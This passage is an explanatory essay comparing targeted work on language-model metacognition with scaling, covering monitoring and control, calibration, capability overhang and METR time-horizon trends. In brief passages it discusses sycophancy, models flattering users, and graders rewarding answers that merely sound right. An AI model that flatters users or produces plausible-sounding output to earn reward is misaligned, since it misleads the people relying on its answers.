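# Metacognition versus scaling in language models, and what unused reasoning skills would imply

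## What is being compared: metacognition, scaling and unused ability

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is doubtful, switching strategy, or deciding to check a step again. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, do some of this, but unevenly. Developers can improve it by scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute") to train or run a model, so that metacognition improves along with other abilities. They can also target metacognition directly through training, prompting or software. The alignment researcher Seth Herd compared the two routes in a post on 12 February 2026, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* ("slop" is output that reads well but is wrong). It is still unclear which route yields more, and how much of the needed skill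 today's models already have but don't use.

### One wrong step

Chen and Arora (2024) use a math problem as an illustration in *LLM Metacognition*, a lecture from a Princeton course. A container holds half a litre of water, and every minute a scientist adds half as much water as it already holds. The task is to find the smallest positive whole number n such that the volume in litres is never in the range from n to n + 1.

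On the correct reading, the volume grows by half each minute: 0.5, 0.75, 1.125, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70. There are values between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, but none between 4 and 5, so n is 4.

Suppose a model takes the added water to be half of the *starting* amount, a fixed 250 millilitres. The first step still gives 0.75 litres, so nothing looks wrong, but the second gives 1.0 instead of 1.125. The volume then keeps rising by a quarter of a litre per step forever and lands in every interval, so the problem has no answer on this reading.

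Monitoring would detect that the question requires a number while the working implies that no such number exists, and the estimated chance that the setup is right should then drop sharply. Control would act on that estimate by stopping the list of volumes, going back to the sentence that set the increment and starting again from the second minute. A model without monitoring keeps adding quarter litres until it reaches its length limit or settles on some number. A model that monitors but lacks control writes that something looks wrong and then carries on. In a subtler failure, the model rechecks only the sums, which are correct (0.75 plus 0.25 is 1.0), and so doesn't find the misreading.

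Scaling can address the same error in other ways. A larger or better-trained model may never misread the sentence. With more compute at answering time, a developer can run the problem twenty times and keep the most common answer, which works if the misreading is rare but fails if the model usually misreads the sentence.

### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, the memory psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object-level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta-level, which keeps an updated model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or end an action. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone returns no information, so a system that controls its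 thinking also needs a logically separate monitoring component.

Monitoring and control can fail separately, and the outcome often doesn't show which one failed. In an experiment Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item on a list until they were sure they could recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49% of the items. They may have misjudged how well they had learned the material (monitoring), or they may have had doubts and stopped anyway (control). The same ambiguity arises when a model gives a wrong answer without checking it.

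In a language model, both levels normally run in the same network and share one reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working towards an answer, so the split between them is functional. A scaffold, which is software around the model that structures its steps, can separate them into different calls to the model, one for solving and one for checking.

Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own thinking as data that could be distorted, and studied the distortions by comparing the reports with what people can actually do. This approach works well for language models too. When a model writes "let me double-check" in its trace, it takes further evidence to show that it then checked something, and that it checked the right thing.

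Researchers who study language models use the term far more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition, and many papers that apply the word to any round of reflection and revision. Chen and Arora used it for a model's ability to name the skills that a maths question requires. When they showed a model four worked examples of the skill it had named, scores on a standard set of competition problems rose by at least three points for most of the models they tried. The change is simple and the gain is real, but the method doesn't involve noticing errors. Results described as "metacognition" can come from better examples, a second draft or a confidence score, so pooling them would be a mistake.

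### Signals, strategies and habits

Within the narrower meaning there are still several things a model might have or lack.

- An **internal uncertainty signal** is a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks whether an answer is likely to be right. It can exist even if nothing in the written trace reflects it.
- An **explicit strategy** is a rule in words, such as "before answering, confirm that the question has an answer on your reading of it".
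- An **automatic skill** is doing the right thing at the right moment with nobody asking, for example rereading the water problem just when the quarter-litre steps turn out to leave no gaps.

Psychologists draw a similar line for people. In the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) distinguishes monitoring based on feelings (a name being on the tip of the tongue, an answer coming easily) from monitoring based on beliefs about one's own abilities. The feelings are useful but fallible, because in hurried reasoning an answer that comes easily feels correct even when the thinker has overlooked something relevant. John Flavell, the child psychologist who coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, also accepted that people may activate metacognitive knowledge consciously or unconsciously.

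Herd places strategies and habits on a continuum because people turn strategies into habits with practice. In a model, training plays the role of practice. The survey by Liu and colleagues adds a distinction from educational psychology between knowing a strategy and *conditional* knowledge, which is knowing when and why to use it. For example, a model can explain when asked that rereading a question catches misreadings, but still not reread the questions it is given.

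Each problem has a different remedy. If a usable signal exists but nothing acts on it, outside software can read the signal and trigger a retry. If the model has the strategy but doesn't use it, a prompt may be enough, though requiring the strategy on every question wastes computation on the easy ones and may do harm. If the model lacks the skill, it needs training. Only cases that can be fixed without training count as *unused* ability.

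### Calibration and discrimination

Monitoring quality has two standard measures, and a model can easily do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One score for it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

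Take two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated on the 60 right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence stated on the 40 wrong answers | 60% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 89% |
| Actual rate of being right | 60% | 60% |
| Discrimination (50% is chance) | 50% | 100% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model B's confidence separates its right and wrong answers perfectly, even though the model is overconfident by 29 points.

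B is much better for control. Suppose there is enough compute to retry 40 questions, and a retry fixes half of the wrong answers it touches. B retries everything below 90% confidence, which is exactly its 40 errors, and ends with 80 right. A can only pick at random, so on average it retries 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones. It ends with 68 right, assuming a retry never spoils a correct answer. A developer who knows the pattern can also correct B's overconfidence by relabelling 95% as "right" and 80% as "wrong", but no relabelling helps A. Better calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers to distrust.

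A stronger model's confidence may separate its right answers from its wrong ones more cleanly simply because the model is better at the task, even if its monitoring hasn't improved. Psychologists correct for this by measuring monitoring relative to skill at the task, using a ratio that Liu and colleagues describe, meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. Here *d*′ measures how well someone does the task, and meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. Anyone who argues that scaling improves metacognition needs a correction like this, because bigger models may only be getting more questions right.

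### Three places to spend compute

In pretraining, a network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model. Performance has improved unusually regularly with compute, following a power law, which means roughly that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the prediction error by the same proportion.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the outcome, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), an AI governance paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates the growing importance of this stage to late 2024, when "reasoning models" trained to write long reasoning traces appeared.

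Inference means running a finished model. Developers scale it by allowing longer reasoning traces or many parallel attempts, and this extra computation can substitute for model size, within limits. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini through recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges batches of its own attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

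These routes interact. Extra inference did little for earlier models, and Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with making it useful. This is plausibly because a long trace helps only if the model uses it to do something useful, such as drop a bad approach or catch a mistake. In the water problem, another thousand tokens of quarter-litre steps would not help.

The line between scaling and targeted work is blurry, because both often use reinforcement learning, sometimes on the same tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right final answers regardless of how the model reached them. But a model that rereads the question at the right moment gets more answers right, so training strengthens rereading even though nobody aimed for that. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models often show this sort of reflective behaviour. Much targeted work also uses reinforcement learning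 but changes the reward, for instance by adding a bonus when the model's stated confidence matches the outcome.

A workable rule is to classify a gain by what developers changed. If they keep the recipe and add compute, that is scaling, whatever skills emerge. If they alter the reward, data, prompt or scaffold to improve monitoring or control, that is targeted work. Some cases are harder to classify. Recursive self-aggregation uses more inference compute but also makes the model weigh its own attempts against each other, so some of its gain comes from scaling and some from targeted work. And once a targeted reward is shown to work, developers will add it to the standard recipe and scale it, and a later observer may well credit scaling for the gain.

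### How "overhang" changed its meaning

Unused ability is called "capability overhang", but "overhang" originally referred to hardware, and the shift in meaning causes confusion. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which there is already plenty of computing hardware when somebody writes the software for powerful AI, so many copies can run as soon as one such system exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in his book *Superintelligence*, and a commenter on the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* recalls that he was discussing how abruptly advanced AI might take off. The commenter also agreed that people should define the concept every time they use it, which still seems right.

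LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term for a closely related situation, in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The Alignment Forum's *Computing Overhang* lists a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as a reference. In both situations, a valuable resource has built up but can't be fully used until one missing piece arrives, and then all of it becomes available at once.

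By 2022 the stock in question had become the trained model. In *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter, the AI policy expert Jack Clark (2022) wrote of a growing "capabilities overhang" when introducing a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they grew. The following March, in *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) applied the idea to GPT-4, then a week old, arguing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full range of what the model could do. GPT-3 had already provided a good precedent. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering often improves its performance, sometimes by a lot. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that researchers published this trick 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, which means that a publicly released model was a good deal more capable than anybody had realised during that time.

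Clark's sense covers abilities that nobody has found yet. The sense that matters for metacognition is slightly different and easier to test. It covers abilities that existing models do not show by default but could show after changes that take few resources. Goemans and colleagues measure this as the difference in performance between a model and its enhanced states. They include gains from extra inference compute, which suits their aim of anticipating what people might do with a released model. In a comparison between scaling and targeted work, however, including those gains would credit some of the effect of scaling to targeted work. Anyone measuring unused ability for that comparison therefore has to hold the inference budget fixed, or at least report it.

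Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised the related term "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Unhobbling is the act of removing whatever holds a model back, whereas an overhang is a stock of ability. Unhobbling is also broader because it includes adding new equipment, such as tools and longer memory, as well as unlocking skills the model already had.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) gave "capability overhang" a business meaning, defining it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. It also reported that the typical power user uses seven times as much compute as the typical user. Three days later, Osborne (2026) used the term in *How countries can end the capability overhang* for the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Fortune (2026) reported that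 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, found the concept coming up repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, OpenAI and Microsoft share the message that the bottleneck is users rather than models.

That may well be true, but it has almost no bearing on metacognition. If every office worker became a power user, the business gap would shrink, but a model that fails to recheck its reading of a question would still fail to do so. The seven-to-one figure measures people's habits, so it is no evidence that the model has skills it fails to use.

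### What "outpace" might mean

Herd suspected that easy gains in metacognition were available, but was cautious about the evidence. Studies of prompting, scaffolds and training suggested that models' metacognition can improve, but none convincingly showed how these methods compare with simply continuing to scale. Herd was mainly unsure whether improvements in metacognition could outpace the capability gains they enable. People who discuss this question often mean something else by "outpace", and three readings need to be distinguished.

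Metacognition and scaling can be compared by yield, the improvement each gives per unit of effort. The unit might be a dollar, a month of a researcher's time or a quantity of compute, and the choice can change which has the higher yield. For example, a prompt takes almost no effort to write, but it may lengthen every answer the model gives, which uses more compute. One common measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made some other way.

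The comparison can also be read as a question of timing, namely whether scaling will close the gap before targeted work has proved worthwhile. Even a method that yields large gains can soon be overtaken. Suppose it is worth an eightfold increase in training compute, while developers quadruple the compute behind their best models every year. Scaling then catches up in log 8 / log 4 = 1.5 years. But if the method works just as well on each new generation of models, its advantage persists. The answer therefore depends on whether the gains from the two routes add up or overlap, which a test on a single model cannot reveal.

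On the *balance* reading, the question is whether metacognition will improve faster than the other capabilities it helps improve. Herd had this reading in mind, and it concerns safety more than efficiency. A model that catches its own errors is a more trustworthy research assistant, but it is also better at other tasks, including ones its developers don't want it to do well. Targeted work on metacognition could easily beat scaling on yield and still fail on balance, if each improvement in error-catching brought an equal improvement in general competence. Scaling could also succeed on balance if self-monitoring happened to grow faster than other capabilities. To settle the question, researchers would have to track metacognition and general capability separately in the same models, using a measure of monitoring that doesn't rise merely because the model gets more answers right.

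## The view that models already have reasoning skills they fail to use

Herd studied complex human thought for about 23 years, using neural network models of brain function, before moving to AI alignment. The view that models have unused skills grew out of a puzzle: language models seem very intelligent in some contexts and wildly incompetent in others. Herd's hypothesis is that weak metacognition explains a major part of this unevenness, and weak memory probably another. As a list of premises, the argument for cheap gains looks like this:

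1. Human competence rests on many metacognitive skills, and people don't notice most of them because the skills have become automatic.
2. Text shows grammar strongly, reasoning weakly and the management of reasoning more weakly still, so pretraining teaches the management of reasoning last.
3. Models nevertheless have many of the right behaviours, but fail to use them when a problem calls for them.
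4. Developers have a commercial reason to fix this.

If all four premises are true, today's models have abilities that a modest amount of work could bring out, and someone will probably do that work soon. The conclusion depends most on premise 3. If that premise were false, models would lack something valuable, and supplying it could take a lot of work.

### Skills that people don't notice

Herd's examples of these skills include asking midway through a complex question what to think about next, recalling provisional conclusions before changing topic, building the best case against a favoured conclusion, and estimating how much a conclusion matters before accepting it. None of these is difficult, and much of the skill is remembering to do them in the right context.

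People stop noticing such thoughts once practice has turned them into habits, just as expert skiers can't list most of the skills they use. A coach can watch someone ski, but nobody can watch another person decide to recheck an assumption, so people rarely discuss or teach these mental habits. Psychologists have sorted them only into broad categories, and Herd found no method in their work for identifying finer ones.

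The brain also has regions, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, that signal conflict and error, and circuits in the basal ganglia that learn from reward to halt physical or mental actions likely to turn out badly. In the comments, Herd suggested that the word "wait", very common in reasoning traces, does a similar job in language models.

This premise is plausible but hard to check. If people overlook these skills because the skills are invisible, nobody can count them either. Herd concedes that nobody knows how many there are, exactly how people learn them or how important they are.

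Two commenters doubted that metacognition matters much. One pointed out that models' ordinary skills have so far improved faster than their metacognition, and asked why anyone expects this to reverse. The other said they already had a "mildly superintelligent" maths assistant with no self-awareness that they could notice. On this view, weak metacognition hurts performance by an unknown amount that varies by task, and one way to explore the effect would be to train a model for capability and *against* metacognition. Herd had argued earlier in the exchange that systems far above human level will understand themselves anyway, but nobody in the thread replied to the first commenter or addressed the size of the effect.

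The maths assistant is weaker evidence than it looks. Self-awareness is only a small part of metacognition (perhaps 1 to 10%, by Herd's guess), so a system that seems to have none could still be good at dropping a failing approach. Mathematics is also unusual because a proof can be checked step by step, which makes up for some of the monitoring a model doesn't do. The first commenter's point is harder to answer. If ordinary skills keep improving quickly while metacognition lags, then metacognition isn't much of a bottleneck, at least on the tasks where that progress occurs.

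### The case for "wise machines"

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) make a separate case for metacognition, focusing on problems without a checkable answer. They write, "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." The group includes psychologists and AI researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. They first posted the argument in November 2024, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the current version in February 2026.

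They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving *intractable* problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. A problem can be intractable because it involves conflicting values with no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the underlying process keeps changing, or because finding the best answer would take too much computation.

People approach such problems with object-level strategies, including rules of thumb, causal stories and formal procedures such as medical risk scores. These strategies often conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. Johnson and colleagues therefore argue that a metacognitive layer has to find the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result is reasonable.

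One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the patient's unusual situation makes the colleague's expertise less relevant, and adopts the colleague's view. Her expertise in cardiology stays the same throughout, but it helps that she notices its limits and acts on them.

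Johnson and colleagues suggest that weak metacognition is why current AI copes badly with new situations, explains itself poorly, cooperates poorly and is less safe than it could be. They point out that models often invent an answer when "I don't know" would be correct, and misjudge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Their article is an opinion piece with no new experiment, and its argument rests mostly on an analogy with people. The four failings could easily have separate causes, in which case better metacognition would fix only some of them.

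Johnson and colleagues have also narrowed their claim. In a May 2025 revision, they wrote that AI systems particularly struggle with metacognition as a whole. In the published version, they limit this to *perspectival* metacognition, the skills for managing and combining different viewpoints on a situation, such as intellectual humility and weighing competing interests. They treat checking one's reasoning on a well-structured task as a different kind of metacognition, so their "weak link" is not quite the same as Herd's. A model could become excellent at catching slips in its working, as in the water problem, and still be poor at judging whose view to trust.

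They also urge care in comparing models with humans, because people use metacognition largely to conserve limited mental resources, while a machine with plenty of compute might rationally put in far more effort. If models manage their thinking less than people do, that would not by itself prove that they are missing something useful.

### Whether the skills carry over between subjects

The commenter who asked about ordinary skills outrunning metacognition also questioned whether a system with superb metacognition would learn ordinary skills quickly in any new field, as some people expect. Metacognitive skills, like other skills, carry over only as far as they are general, so if ordinary skills learned in simulation transfer poorly to the real world, metacognitive skills learned in simulation may too. As evidence, the commenter cited a study in which probes, simple programs that read a model's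 internal activity, evaluated the model's answers well on familiar kinds of problem but not always on others.

Herd didn't reply directly to this in the thread either, but the post had already acknowledged that these internal signals don't generalise very well between topics, and that people's metacognition also seems to vary with their expertise. In reply to a different commenter, Herd argued that a lot of metacognition is fairly general-purpose, giving the example of stopping to summarise before spending $100 on compute.

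Both sides may be right, one about control and the other about monitoring. A control habit such as pausing before a demanding step depends on noticing that the step is demanding, which works much the same way in law and chemistry. Monitoring usually requires more knowledge of the subject. In the water problem, the rule "check that the question has an answer on your reading" would help with almost any exam question, but seeing that adding a fixed quarter-litre hits every interval takes some mathematics. If monitoring is mostly tied to subjects, developers will have to improve it subject by subject, and the gains will take considerably more work than Herd's argument suggests.

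### What text leaves out

Every grammatical sentence is an example of grammar, so a network that predicts text gets an enormous number of examples. Text shows reasoning less directly, because a writer may give a conclusion and leave out some of the steps. It shows how people manage their reasoning even less directly. Herd observes that some texts describe the rules of reasoning, fewer describe rules for thinking about thinking, and even fewer describe the skills involved. People can also learn these skills by guessing that a habit would help, testing it and practising it until it sticks.

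Editing widens the gap. A published solution to the water problem would go 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 and so on, without showing that the author first wrote 1.0, noticed something was wrong and reread the question. Some text does keep the false starts, such as forum threads where people correct themselves. So if this argument is right, models should still learn these skills, but late and unevenly.

A commenter proposed filling the gap with recordings of skilled people thinking aloud as they work, synchronised with their notes. The commenter suspected that "a few billion hours" of this would be extremely valuable for training, and joked that out-of-work professionals might soon make a living by recording themselves. Herd called this an excellent point, and added that researchers have done very few think-aloud studies since the method was popular in the early decades of cognitive psychology, but now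 have a new incentive to do them.

The recordings might well help, but two billion hours of them would take a million people working full-time for a year and, at $30 an hour, cost $60 billion. A smaller collection might provide much of the benefit. A more serious problem is that if experts don't notice their automatic skills, as Herd's first premise holds, they won't voice them either. The recordings would then capture deliberate strategies and moments of doubt but miss many of the habits that supposedly matter most. Recording people on problems they find hard would probably reveal more, because people fall back on deliberate strategies when habit fails.

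### Having a behaviour and using it

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. If text hardly teaches the management of reasoning, it is odd that models have the behaviours at all. The best way to reconcile the premises is to suppose that text contains many examples of people checking, backtracking and doubting, but little about what prompted them to do so. A model could then learn how to recheck a step without learning when to.

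Herd's main evidence that models are in this position is a November 2025 comparison of human and model reasoning by Kargupta and colleagues, who concluded that models have behaviours associated with success but fail to use them spontaneously. They studied mostly open models, such as Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. Herd strongly suspected but did not know that many of the same weaknesses persisted in the leading models of early 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so new evidence is needed to tell whether they still have these weaknesses.

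Reinforcement learning is the obvious way to teach timing, but according to what Herd calls a loose consensus, it mostly selects among behaviours a model already has and builds few new ones. Herd accepts that, to the extent this is true, it would limit how useful reinforcement learning is for creating metacognitive skills.

A made-up example shows why it matters how often a model uses a skill before training. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at each training problem and rereads the question at the right moment in 5% of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt includes the reread is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, so training nearly always has a good example to reinforce. If the model rereads in only one attempt in 10,000, the chance falls to about 0.6%, and training almost never has such an example.

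The limit is thus a serious problem if models lack the skills, but a much smaller one if they have them and use them at the wrong times. Another commenter on Herd's post similarly described early reasoning training as turning existing skills up or down so that models use them at the right times and frequencies, but expected that much larger amounts of training would improve the skills themselves.

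Herd adds that selection can assemble complex skills from simple ones. Suppose a good recovery takes three steps in a row: noticing a doubt, finding the assumption behind it, and restarting from there. A model that takes each step 20% of the time completes the sequence 0.8% of the time. If training raises each step to 80%, the model completes the sequence 51% of the time, which would look like a new skill to a user.

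Johnson and colleagues worry that, because the reward in training usually depends only on the output, a model might copy a wise person's decisions without being able to reason wisely. They suggest either training a model first to recognise when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate and then to carry it out, or rewarding only the correct combination of strategy and answer. Their co-lead Igor Grossmann argues in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* that breaking wisdom down into specific strategies gives developers a concrete plan.

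They also suggest that no amount of training may bring current models to human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language will make a squirrel talk. They suspect that human metacognition comes mainly from evolution, while people learn object-level strategies mainly from experience. A language model produces one token at a time, with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones and little explicit planning. A commenter on Herd's post raised the related concern that a model doesn't change while it works, so it can carry a suspicion forward only by writing it down. Richer internal memory might let doubts build up before the mistake becomes obvious.

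If this is right, there may be little unused skill to release, and developers would need new architectures. Herd's account is more hopeful because it gives learning a bigger role, with evolution supplying the mechanisms and people building the skills through practice. The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite findings that models can monitor and control some of their internal activity and, on easier problems, can judge whether a step led in the right direction. The reasoning trace also provides a kind of feedback loop, since everything the model writes becomes input for the next step. So current models have some metacognition, but this doesn't show how much it could improve.

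### Why developers would work on it

Better metacognition could improve any given model's performance, which gives developers an incentive to work on it. Herd considers this incentive the strongest reason to expect progress beyond ordinary scaling. More reliable models are also worth more to businesses. In an earlier post, *System 2 alignment*, Herd predicted that developers would adapt strategies from deliberate human thinking to improve capabilities and reduce costs. Users can experiment too, because plugins for coding agents such as Claude Code make it easy to try different scaffolds.

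However, developers have an incentive to supply whatever users reward, which isn't always accuracy. One commenter observed that slop is often rewarded when a model is talking to people, so better metacognition might greatly reduce slop in code but only slightly in conversation. Herd agreed that the core cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, would remain however capable the model was. But Herd expects models to become much more valuable as parts of systems that replace human work, where correct answers matter more than flattery. Training will probably serve both uses, so some of the incentive to produce slop would remain.

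If the gains are large and easy to get, developers have a strong incentive to pursue them, so it is unclear why well-funded ones haven't already done so. Herd's argument implies that people overlook skills they can't see. That may have been true for a while, but it becomes less convincing with each new generation of models. Herd thought that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 already planned better, possibly because of work of this kind, and admitted that published studies don't help much to predict how soon further improvements will come. An overhang that existed in early 2026 may be much smaller by now.

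### Which claims could prove false

Two of the claims are hard to test as stated. Herd's first premise refers to unnoticed skills that nobody can yet list, and the claim that wisdom depends on metacognition is true partly because of how Johnson and colleagues define wisdom. The other claims are empirical and could turn out to be wrong.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models have useful behaviours that they fail to use | Cheap changes that trigger the behaviours at the right moments bring no gain at the same inference budget |
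| Weak metacognition explains much of models' unevenness | Models get much better at catching errors but remain just as uneven |
| Pretraining teaches the management of reasoning last | As base models grow, it improves as early and as fast as reasoning does |
| Many metacognitive skills are general | Training them in one subject does nothing for other subjects |
| Reinforcement learning can teach timing | Models write "wait" more often, but their rechecks are no more useful |
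| Current architectures can reach human-level metacognition | Progress stalls well below that level under every training method, while new architectures pass it |
| Developers will take the gains soon | Outsiders keep finding cheap ways to switch on skills that new models don't use |

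## The views that scaling will supply these skills or multiply their value

Even if models have reasoning skills they fail to use, drawing them out may not be worth the effort. One view is that general training with more compute will soon fix the problem anyway, which is a reason to wait. Another is that scaling and work on unused skills each make the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to ask which yields more. That is a reason to start the work now and expect larger returns on later models.

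### The bitter lesson

The usual source for the first view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which the reinforcement learning researcher looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so massively more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. In chess, researchers spent decades trying to encode what good players know, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied above all on searching enormous numbers of positions.

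*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets for training notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a two-year project has to improve a model as much as about 17 times the training compute would (4.1 × 4.1) just to match what its developers would have gained by waiting, unless the improvement carries over to the bigger models.

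In a current version of the view, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, pretraining. A method for improving metacognition would then be another way to harness that intelligence, and pretraining would limit how much it could do. But this is compatible with Herd's view, because if pretraining supplies the intelligence and these techniques harness it poorly, there is a capability overhang.

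The bitter lesson counts against some kinds of targeted work more than others. A hand-written checklist of thinking habits is the sort of built-in human knowledge that has tended to lose to general methods that use more compute. The lesson counts less against a reward for well-calibrated confidence, because the model has to learn how to earn that reward, and it can learn more with more compute.

### How right answers can teach checking

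Scaling can supply metacognition only if ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens habits such as rereading. That can happen quickly in a simplified version of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a set of problems, a checker marks the final answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate only the attempts that ended correctly.

Suppose the model rereads the question in 5% of attempts. Attempts with a reread succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 30% of the time. Then rereading appears in

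(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

of the *correct* attempts. If the model copies that mix, it starts the next round at 12%, and later rounds take it to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Each round multiplies the odds of a reread by 0.8/0.3, the ratio of the two success rates. The same arithmetic applies to backtracking or changing strategy. Nobody has to know that the habit exists, which is a big advantage if Herd is right that people overlook most of these habits.

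This stops working when rereading doesn't affect the reward, because the ratio is then 1 and the habit stays as common as it was. That is harmless if the model never misreads questions, but it is a problem if the grader scores answers that merely sound right as highly as right ones, because rereading would then improve the answers without raising the reward.

This mechanism should work best where answers are easy to check, and the evidence mostly fits. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 test, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setup, though there may also be too little data to detect any.

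The AI evaluation nonprofit METR has also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak self-monitoring might explain both results, but so might poor taste or a lack of relevant knowledge.

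### How fast general progress has been

Targeted work on these skills has to compete with the pace of general progress, which METR tracks with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used 228 tasks, largely in software, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

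*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A metacognitive method that lengthened a model's horizon by half would add about 0.58 doublings, the same gain as waiting between seven and eight weeks if horizons double every 89 days.

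When METR moved its evaluations to different software for its January update, it accidentally tested how much a scaffold matters. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same with both (116 and 119 minutes). So changing the general-purpose scaffold seems to be worth a couple of months of progress at most. But METR wasn't trying to improve metacognition with either scaffold, so one built for that purpose might do better.

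The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the human times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

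Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same gain in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the horizons describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Herd would predict roughly this gap if the messier tasks inside companies need more self-monitoring than benchmark tasks do. But internal work also involves missing context and unclear instructions, and better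 metacognition would only partly fix those problems.

### The pretraining-loss record

Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring what scaling does on its own. A base model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token.

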